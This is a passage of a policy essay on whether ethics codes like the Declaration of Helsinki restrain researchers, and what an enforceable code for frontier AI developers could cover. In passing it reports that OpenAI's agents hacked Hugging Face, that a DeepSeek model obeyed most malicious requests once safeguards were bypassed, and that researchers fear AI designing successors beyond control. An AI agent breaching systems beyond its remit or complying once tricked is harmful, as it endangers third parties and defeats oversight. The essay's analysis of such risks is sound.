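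Some newer ventures may not need American approval, because their customers can travel. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with $30 million, had been looking at countries where embryo editing is allowed, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was still studying whether the method could be made safe.

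A start-up called Minicircle has gone further, offering an experimental muscle-building gene therapy for about $25,000 in Próspera, a privately run economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. Próspera lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Honduras's Supreme Court struck down the law behind the zone in September 2024, but Próspera kept operating. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only the first phase of testing, so some customers may not have to leave the United States.

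### Rules that follow the product

A regulator has no authority over a foreign hospital, but it can influence a company that wants to sell a drug in the regulator's own country, as the FDA's old rule on the Declaration showed. The European Union likewise requires foreign trials to protect participants in ways equivalent to its own rules. A sponsor that applies to the FDA must also show that foreign data are valid and relevant to American patients, as an FDA official explained in Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*. In March 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner had tested for lung cancer only in China. The FDA's advisers had voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial.

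This power depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company can save $20 million by cutting corners on consent abroad, and approval in the United States is worth $2 billion. If only an inspection could reveal the breach, and inspectors visit 0.7% of foreign sites, the company's expected loss is $14 million, so cheating is profitable. At the 1.9% rate for American sites, the expected loss would be $38 million, which is more than the company saves. Real trials have many sites, and inspectors favour the biggest, so the true risk is higher. But a modest increase in foreign inspections could greatly reduce the incentive to cheat.

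Host countries can also review the research themselves. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host country to approve international collaborative research. In Kano, a second committee might have tried to contact the first and found that it didn't exist. Double review wouldn't have stopped Halford, who didn't seek approval from a committee in either country.

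The TRUST code specifically targets "ethics dumping", the export of research that would be unacceptable at home. An EU-funded project published it in 2018 as the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*. Its 23 articles include a rule that researchers should not do in a poor country what a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict. The code allows exceptions for local conditions, such as diseases that rich countries don't have, but the Surfaxin plan would still have broken the rule.

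The European Commission applies the TRUST code to research it funds, so a university that ignores the code risks its grant, but a start-up funded by private investors does not face that risk. The code also concentrates on resource-poor settings, although Yom-Tov and Ofran point out that trials increased in wealthy Hong Kong too. The United Arab Emirates is not resource-poor either.

### What an AI developer can move

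Parts of an AI project can move to almost any country, while a clinical trial has to take place where there are patients. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send to another continent in about 13 minutes. Researchers can fly abroad, and a developer can rent computing power in a country where it owns nothing.

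Data centres are much harder to relocate. A large one takes a year or more to build and can use as much electricity as a city. Its advanced chips come from only a few manufacturers, and the US government restricts their export. A frontier developer that wanted to leave the United States could take its model immediately, but might wait years for enough computing power to train the next one. A developer that only wanted to run its existing model would need far less computing power.

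The clearest cases of relocation involve Chinese companies and American export controls. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore that year, and Meta agreed to buy it in December. The Chinese government then began reviewing the sale, so moving the staff had not freed the company from Chinese oversight.

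There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its research to escape a safety law. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he took it back within days. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after California passed SB 53. But SB 53 requires little of developers, so their staying is almost no evidence of how they would react to a law that could stop a training run.

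Companies have been more willing to withhold products. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Google released its Bard chatbot in the European Union about two months later than in most of the world, after the Irish regulator asked about privacy. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its new image-reading models out of the European Union because the rules were unpredictable.

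These disputes were mainly about privacy, not dangerous capabilities, but the Italian one shows that a rich market can change how a foreign company behaves. The AI Act uses the same kind of power, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever the company trained it. However, a drug maker earns nothing from a drug until it can sell it, while an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, and that model can cause damage from inside the company. An American can also fly to Próspera for an injection, and people in Europe can similarly download a model from abroad if its developer publishes the weights.

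### The argument from China

The most common political objection to restraint is that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will take the lead. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The argument depends on Chinese developers being close behind and unwilling to accept similar limits. It also assumes that they would keep advancing at the same speed if the Americans paused, and that their lead would be worse than the danger the pause was meant to reduce.

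Chinese developers are fairly close behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. A rule that delayed every new American model by three months would use up less than half of the average lead, but three-quarters of the smallest one. A one-year pause would normally erase the lead if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed.

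Chinese companies might not take the lead during an American pause, because some of them learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, is a cheap way to catch up with that model but doesn't help much in surpassing it. Chinese companies also have less access to advanced chips. An American pause would therefore probably help them catch up more than it would help them get ahead.

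Theft is also a concern for anyone who fears a Chinese lead, since most companies have disclosed little about how they protect model weights. Theft of its weights could end a developer's seven-month lead in 13 minutes, even if the developer had not slowed down.

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised through an industry alliance in December 2024 to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks. Their practice is weak, however, and the Future of Life Institute's index of December 2025 gave Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba no grade above D, though xAI and Meta did about as badly. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that one DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with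 8% for the American models it tested.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their models if the service could influence public opinion. California and New York have no such requirement. But the Chinese checks focus on political content, so they offer little protection against cyberattacks or loss of control.

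The Chinese government does sometimes restrain its own scientists. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. But the government may be much less willing to stop AI research, because AI promises large military and economic advantages, which edited babies did not.

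The fear of losing to China is therefore a serious objection to a long American pause, but a weak objection to safety tests that take a few weeks. It is weaker still when the main danger is that a developer will lose control of its own model, because being ahead of China would not protect Americans from that.

Drug regulation suggests that conditions on market access could reach companies in both the United States and China. In 2017 China joined the international body that issues the Good Clinical Practice guidelines, and Chinese drug companies that want to sell in America have to run trials the FDA will accept. The AI Act likewise covers DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI when they offer models in the European Union. But many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and losing access to the European market would do little harm to a company that earns little there.

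## Whether codes change what researchers do

Regulators, editors and funders can act only on research they hear about. When research happens out of their sight, on a private island or inside a company's own data centre, what gets done depends a lot on what the researchers themselves think is permissible. A professional code could in principle influence them directly, even when they would face no penalty for ignoring it.

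To show that a code changes what researchers do, we would have to compare researchers who had a code with similar researchers who had none, or the same researchers before and after a code took effect. A rise in the number of papers that mention ethics approval after a new rule isn't enough, because researchers may be treating participants better or may only be filling in more forms.

### Beecher's list and the Tuskegee study

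Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, came close to recording what researchers did. In June 1966 he described 22 studies in the New England Journal of Medicine in which respectable researchers had endangered patients or left them uninformed. In one, doctors withheld an effective antibiotic from 157 typhoid patients, and Beecher estimated that 23 people died as a result. He had also read 100 consecutive studies on people that a leading journal published in 1964, and he thought 12 were unethical.

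Most of this research was done before the WMA adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, so it is better evidence about the Nuremberg Code, which evidently hadn't restrained these doctors. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist, wrote that American doctors saw the Nuremberg Code as a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary one for themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated Beecher's count ten years later by the same standard, which would have given us a rough before-and-after comparison for the Declaration.

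The Tuskegee study is a better test, because it went on for eight years after 1964. The doctors never told the men that they were part of an experiment, which broke the Declaration's plainest rule. They were open about the study with other doctors and published about a dozen papers on it. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco, objected in 1966 and again in 1968. A government panel reviewed the study in 1969 and decided to continue it, and local doctors' associations supported the decision.

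Buxtun eventually gave his documents to a journalist. The Associated Press ran the story in July 1972, and the government ended the study that autumn. Congress held hearings and in 1974 passed a law that gave ethics committees a statutory basis.

The Declaration deserves little credit for any of this, which was mostly the work of two stubborn men, a news agency and Congress. American researchers already had to submit to committee review because a funder had required it in 1966. The case for the Declaration is stronger abroad. In his ruling in the Pfizer case, Parker traced other countries' consent laws partly to it.

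### Who has read the Declaration

A code can hardly persuade someone who doesn't know what it says. *An international survey of physicians regarding clinical trials* tested doctors at two large university hospitals, in Kyoto and Seoul. In Kyoto 97% said they knew the Declaration, and in Seoul 74% did. But only 63% and 57% answered all four true-or-false questions about it correctly. (Someone who guessed every answer would have had a 6% chance.)

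Fewer people know the Declaration elsewhere. *Training needs of health researchers in research ethics in Cameroon* (Ateudjieu, Tchio-Nighie and colleagues, 2022) reports that 66% of about 134 health researchers knew of it, 61% had read it and 51% had used it. *Biomedical research ethics in Cameroon* reports that 57% of 182 medical residents and students in the country didn't know it existed and 13% knew what was in it. *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital* found that about half the staff surveyed at a Riyadh hospital were unaware of it.

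People may learn the rules by doing research. In *Knowledge of and attitudes towards medical research ethics*, a small survey of new doctoral students in Slovenia, 66% of those with research experience knew the Declaration's content, compared with 29% of the rest. But among the 136 trainee doctors in Nigeria studied in *Trainee resident participation in health research in a resource-constrained setting*, 49% of those doing research had at least a fair awareness of the Declaration, compared with 38% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain.

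These figures are weak evidence of how doctors behave. A doctor may know the Declaration by heart and still ignore it, or may follow most of it without ever having read it, because the ethics committee's form requires a consent sheet and a risk assessment.

### Belief in norms

Researchers who believe in the ideals of science might behave better whether or not they have read a code. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, Brooker and Allum (2024) analysed a survey of 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. Respondents reported how often in the past three years they had engaged in any of eight questionable practices, such as hiding results that contradicted their theories or working without required ethical approval. They also reported how strongly they supported ideals such as sharing findings openly.

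Researchers with stronger ideals reported slightly fewer questionable practices. A researcher one standard deviation more committed to the ideals scored only 0.15 of a standard deviation lower on questionable practices, so ideals explain roughly 2% of the differences between people. Researchers whose institution had no written statement on integrity scored about 0.1 higher than those who knew of one. Providing integrity training made almost no difference. Researchers in industry scored about 0.2 higher than academics, which is discouraging for AI because companies dominate the field.

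Differences between institutions accounted for less than 1% of the variation. If written codes mattered a great deal, we might expect institutions to differ more, but many European universities probably have codes too similar to allow much comparison.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch survey of 6,813 academics. About half admitted to frequently engaging in at least one of 11 questionable practices, and an estimated 8.3% had made up or manipulated data in the past three years. The questions about data used a method that adds randomness to the answers, so that researchers can estimate the overall rate but nobody can tell what any one person did.

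The table shows how the odds of misbehaving changed with each extra standard deviation on three scales. A figure below 1 means less misbehaviour.

| Scale | Frequent questionable practices | Made-up or manipulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Support for scientific norms | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Belief that reviewers would detect misbehaviour | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.62 |
| Pressure to publish | 1.22 | 1.09 (not significant) |

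From the average of 8.3%, the odds ratio of 0.79 for belief in norms would lower the share who falsify data to about 6.7%, and the odds ratio of 0.62 for fear of reviewers would lower it to about 5.3%. Fear of reviewers may therefore matter more for serious fraud than belief in norms does, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Both surveys depend on what people were willing to admit, and where the response rate could be measured, only about a fifth of those invited to the Dutch survey took part. The direction of cause is also unclear, since someone who cuts corners may lower their ideals afterwards to feel better about it. Finally, the norms concerned honest science, so a researcher could support all of them and still build something dangerous.

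Researchers also decide for themselves which rules matter. *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* reports that about 91% of 1,573 researchers in Portugal admitted to at least one questionable practice, but mostly to practices they didn't consider serious.

### Experiments with codes, reminders and oaths

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who sees a code. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) did this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The ACM adopted the first version in 1972, and the code already covers many people in AI.

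In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers were asked to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Roughly half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, everyone then chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

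Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

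The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more on a given dilemma, and a page of text is very unlikely to change decisions that much. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. Participants' jobs were not at stake, which could have made them look either better or worse than they are.

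None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. This side result may be more useful to ethics teachers than the main one. Conscientious students may simply follow the news more closely, but perhaps a notorious case is easier to remember than a principle.

Research on company codes has had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a company had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of business codes in 2008 and reported that about a third found the codes effective and another third found no relationship. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues may explain some of the disagreement. They found that having a code had no detectable effect once they controlled for other features of the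 workplace, but enforcing it did.

A brief moral reminder seemed to reduce cheating in a well-known 2008 experiment, but it did not when the experiment was repeated in 25 laboratories. In the original, students solved number puzzles and reported their own scores, with a chance of being paid for each puzzle solved. Among those who could destroy the evidence before reporting, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77 puzzles on average, and those who had recalled ten books claimed 4.22. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) reported the replication in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. In its main analysis, of 4,674 people, students who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles on average than those who had recalled books.

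Promises do a little better than reminders. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online game about paying tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath cut lying from 56% to 41%, though that result could have been due to chance. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a much smaller effect, and in one of its studies the oath made people less honest. A signed promise may therefore influence behavior more than a code on a website. But the players could gain only small sums by lying, whereas an AI developer who launches first may gain billions.

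The evidence for training courses is also weak. In a 2016 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Ana Marušić and colleagues found 31 studies of ways to promote research integrity. Training sometimes improved attitudes, and practical exercises reduced plagiarism by students, but hardly any studies checked whether researchers later behaved better in their own work.

Since 2023, every major publisher has issued rules requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1 to 2% of authors do so in the fields where anyone has measured disclosure. Authors have a reason not to disclose, because people rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know that AI helped. Castellacci and colleagues argue that voluntary norms work when others can see who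 breaks them and when those who comply benefit quickly.

The NeurIPS conference's 2020 rule on impact statements got nearly everyone to write one, but many authors put little effort into it. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers. Most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters of those who submitted believed reviewers ignored it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small and open to anyone who saw the link, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

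### The scientists who knew about the edited babies

Everyone who worked on editing human embryos knew the main norm. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines had ruled out implanting research embryos since 2003 but set no penalties.

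He Jiankui broke this norm in 2018, but he did not reject ethics codes in general. A journal published his own code of five principles for the field the same week news of the twins came out, and retracted it a few months later.

Several foreign scientists knew about the plan or the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus of Stanford told He Jiankui early in 2018 that the plan was a bad idea, and assumed he would drop it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, heard about a pregnancy that April. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not be kept informed, then stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company until the story became public. Neither man seems to have alerted the authorities. Scientists are used to keeping each other's unpublished work confidential, and it wasn't obvious whom they should have told.

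A reporter for MIT Technology Review broke the news after finding the project in China's trial registry. He Jiankui had registered it only that month, long after the experiment began, probably because he hoped to publish in a leading journal and such journals require registration. So even he made some effort to follow a journal's rule while ignoring a far more important one.

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine without a licence. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court also found that the team had forged ethics documents.

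The norm may still have stopped others. Many laboratories had the necessary tools by 2018, and only one team is known to have used them to make gene-edited babies. But we can't tell how much of this restraint came from the norm, because many countries also had laws against the practice, and most couples could get any medical benefit of editing more safely by choosing among their embryos.

### Protest inside AI companies

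Employees of AI companies have several times tried to impose limits on their employers.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

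Google's conduct therefore changed, at some cost to the company. The drone project continued with other contractors, much as a rejected paper can be published in another journal. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition over AI. By then protest had also become riskier for staff, because Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

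The most powerful staff action so far aimed instead to reinstate a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Many of the staff also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal put in doubt. AI researchers can force a company to change course if nearly all of them act together, but they seem much less likely to do so to delay a product.

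Resignations have had mixed results. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over disagreements that included safety. The founders' departure created another frontier developer, perhaps a more careful one, but it also added to the competition that companies now give as a reason not to slow down.

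Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and promised not to take back their shares. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about risks. California's SB 53 later gave some AI workers legal protection. These steps help people who want to speak up, but none of them required a company to hold back a model.

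In 2026, after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen restrictions, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The staff understood from the Maven protest that one company's refusal only moves the work to another, but signing a letter is still far short of refusing to do the work.

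### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

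The signatories feared that AI systems would soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow AI development. They wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with each other.

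It is difficult to say whether the letter changed anyone's conduct, because it contained no request that the companies could fail to meet. OpenAI paused its model training that month, but Altman attributed the pause to the security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of the signatories run the companies concerned, so it is fair to ask why they didn't slow down themselves. Experts told Nolan that, besides fearing careless rivals, the companies wanted someone neutral to verify that everyone was slowing at once. That is reasonable, but it leaves everyone waiting for someone else. The employees had appealed to the government, but in September the legislators behind three state AI laws wrote their own open letter calling on the companies to work together on pacing (New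 York State Assembly, 2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. By early December, Amodei, Altman and others had made proposals but had not agreed on a way to slow anything down.

Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved on the software site GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Their reasons may have varied, but if nearly a quarter of signatories prefer to stay anonymous even when the request is mild and a chief executive has signed it too, few are likely to refuse an assignment openly.

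### Whether codes work slowly

Defenders of codes can reply that most of this evidence covers too short a time. They can argue that teaching a code to every newcomer for thirty years changes what a profession regards as normal, even if reading it for ten minutes does nothing. A code may also help someone who wants to refuse, because telling a manager that the profession forbids something is easier than saying you would rather not do it. A questionnaire about an imaginary company can't detect either effect.

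Consent is the most persuasive example. Beecher found that only two of the 50 studies he first collected mentioned it. Today, a doctor who injected patients with cancer cells without telling them would horrify colleagues, and probably not because they had looked up the rule. But laws, committees and funders' conditions arrived during the same decades as the codes, and doctors were exposed to all of them at once, so the codes' effect is hard to separate from the rest.

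The survey by Brooker and Allum offers a little support for the view that codes change what researchers do. Late-career researchers reported fewer questionable practices than beginners, by about 0.1 of a standard deviation. They may have absorbed the norms of their field over time, but it is just as possible that careless people leave research or that beginners are under more pressure.

The duty to publish results is a better test, because the WMA has required it since 2000 and for a long time almost nobody punished those who ignored it. In 2018 the British doctor Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 7,274 trials on the European Union's register that should have reported results under EU rules. About half had. Companies had reported 68% of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors only 11%. Eighteen years should have been enough for a slow effect to show, particularly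 at universities, which train new researchers. British universities reported far more of their results soon afterwards, when a parliamentary committee threatened to question those that were behind.

As for protecting people who refuse, most of the recorded cases are of people who objected without success. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen engineers complained to their managers about the test-evading software but didn't go to the authorities. Buxtun complained for years inside the Public Health Service. Porteus and Mello told He Jiankui that they objected to his plan. All of them already knew that something was wrong, and a code could have helped them more by saying whom to tell, especially if the law had protected them for telling.

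A slow effect would also be less useful in AI than it was in medicine. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, as Nolan reports. If that continues, AI systems may be doing most of the research by the time students who learn a code of ethics this year are senior enough to object to any of it.

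## What a code for AI researchers would cover and who could enforce it

Most of the Declaration of Helsinki's rules protect patients who can refuse a trial drug or leave the trial. It has very little on people outside the trial beyond a line about harm to the environment. With frontier AI, outsiders are in the most danger. For example, someone whose hospital loses its records in an automated cyberattack was never in a study and probably didn't know there was one.

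Individual consent, and the right to withdraw that goes with it, can't carry over to AI. In a drug trial, people who refuse don't get the injection. But even if a developer polled ten million people about a training run and 99% agreed to it, going ahead would expose the other 100,000 to whatever the model does. The nearest substitutes are collective, such as a vote in a legislature or seats for the public on a review board, and they still expose people who said no.

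Several other duties need less change because they don't require knowing who might get hurt. An independent committee could review the plan for a large training run before it begins. The developer could decide in advance which test results would make it stop. It could register the run before starting, so that it can't leave a model that turned out badly off the record, and it could report failed safety tests as well as successful ones.

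Reporting needs one adjustment, because a complete account of how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker. A developer could publish the finding and send the method only to regulators and whoever has to fix the weakness. Compensation is harder to adapt because an AI developer, unlike the sponsor of a trial, can't count the people it might have to compensate after a cyberattack.

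### When biologists stopped

Scientists have sometimes held back their own work because it might endanger outsiders, even when no law required them to. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

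In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the method, so they were postponing experiments of their own. Researchers seem to have complied, although the letter carried no penalty.

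The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits if somebody got hurt, which apparently made it easier to agree.

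NIH turned the conclusions into guidelines in 1976 and required its grant holders to follow them. Companies could ignore them in most places, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law in 1977 that covered everyone in the city.

Researchers gave up little by holding back in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and none had a product to sell. Their competitors were also waiting, and everyone knew that a meeting would reconsider the question within months.

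Researchers had more to lose by following the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA once they were racing to clone insulin genes. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The next year a Harvard group took its experiments on human insulin to Porton Down, a British military site, because the American guidelines required stricter containment for human genes than it could get at home. Genentech, a two-year-old company, won the race using an insulin gene it had assembled chemically, a method the guidelines didn't cover.

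In a more recent warning, published in Science in December 2024, 38 scientists argued against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

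Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be off limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. No laboratory seems to have built a mirror cell since, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because the 38 had estimated that it would take at least another decade. It is harder to decide what to do about the intermediate steps. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins) would make them much easier to produce, but it would also bring scientists closer to building a whole mirror cell.

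AI researchers also met at Asilomar, in January 2017, and drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 in an open letter that received more than 30,000 signatures. No leading developer seems to have paused because of it, and Elon Musk, who signed it, launched xAI the same year.

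Most of the people who signed in 2023 had no training run to give up, whereas Berg's group was postponing its own work. The companies that did have training runs also had products on sale and rivals close behind, so they were more like the insulin teams in 1977 than the biologists in 1974.

### One developer out of ten

In medicine, partial compliance still protects many participants. If 95% of researchers obtain consent, roughly 95% of participants get that protection, and the remaining researchers don't undo it. When research endangers people outside the study, as AI research might, one laboratory may be enough to cause a disaster, however carefully the others behave.

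Suppose ten AI developers each have a 95% chance of following a code, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten follow it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that to 90%, each developer would need about a 99% chance of following it.

In practice, developers' decisions would affect one another. A developer might find it easier to hold back if it could see others doing so. But if developers have clauses like OpenAI's on rivals' safeguards, one defection could lead to several.

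A code with a 40% chance of failure can still be useful, because slowing most developers can buy time. For example, ten developers might each be a month behind the next, and all promise to stop for a year just short of some dangerous capability. If only the sixth breaks its promise, the capability arrives five months later than it would have without the code. If each developer has the same 95% chance of keeping its promise, and any that break it carry on at their usual speed, the average delay is nearly nine months.

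That is probably optimistic, since a developer that kept working during the pause might attract staff and money from the others and speed up. That developer might also be the leader, in which case the others would have stopped for nothing. But the biologists took only seven months to go from a letter to an agreement on containment. A pause that long could be worthwhile if AI developers used it for something equally practical, such as finding better ways to keep agents inside the systems they are supposed to work in.

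### Licensing AI engineers

Doctors have an obvious reason to take professional rules seriously, because they can't practise if they lose their licence. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, proposes something similar for AI in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (*Washington University Law Review*, 2025). She thinks companies have too little reason to build safe products and governments lack the expertise to compel them, so she would give engineers more power.

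Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Applicants would study at accredited universities. She wants AI degrees to include safety, security and ethics, which very few now require. Researchers in laboratories and contributors to open-source projects would be exempt. She compares them to physicians who investigate new treatments in a laboratory and so aren't practising medicine.

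This exemption is a problem for an AI version of Helsinki, because the Declaration covers research. Sharma does expect "AI engineering" to include training models, so people who train a model for sale would presumably need a licence, but those who train one only for their company's own research might not.

A federal board would define the profession and, with professional associations, write technical and ethical standards. Sharma suggests that half the board's members could be people who don't practise AI engineering, including some from the general public. Her example of a good standard is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts worked on for six years. If an AI manual took as long and came out today, work on it would have started when GPT-3 was new.

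Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and hold a hearing if necessary. Penalties for engineers would range from extra training and fines to losing their licence. Engineers could appeal.

Sharma borrows a rule from construction to decide who is responsible for a large team's work. In 1981 a walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. His professional society decided that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it, and Missouri took away his licence. Under a similar rule, the person who approves an AI product would be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

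Licensed engineers would also owe a duty to outsiders. American courts were once reluctant to let strangers sue a professional for careless work, but later allowed it in many cases, and a professional can't escape that liability through a contract with a client. Software developers mostly avoid liability today. The duty to outsiders would help people who never agreed to the risk more than any other part of the proposal would, but they could sue only after something had gone wrong, and only if they could show who caused it.

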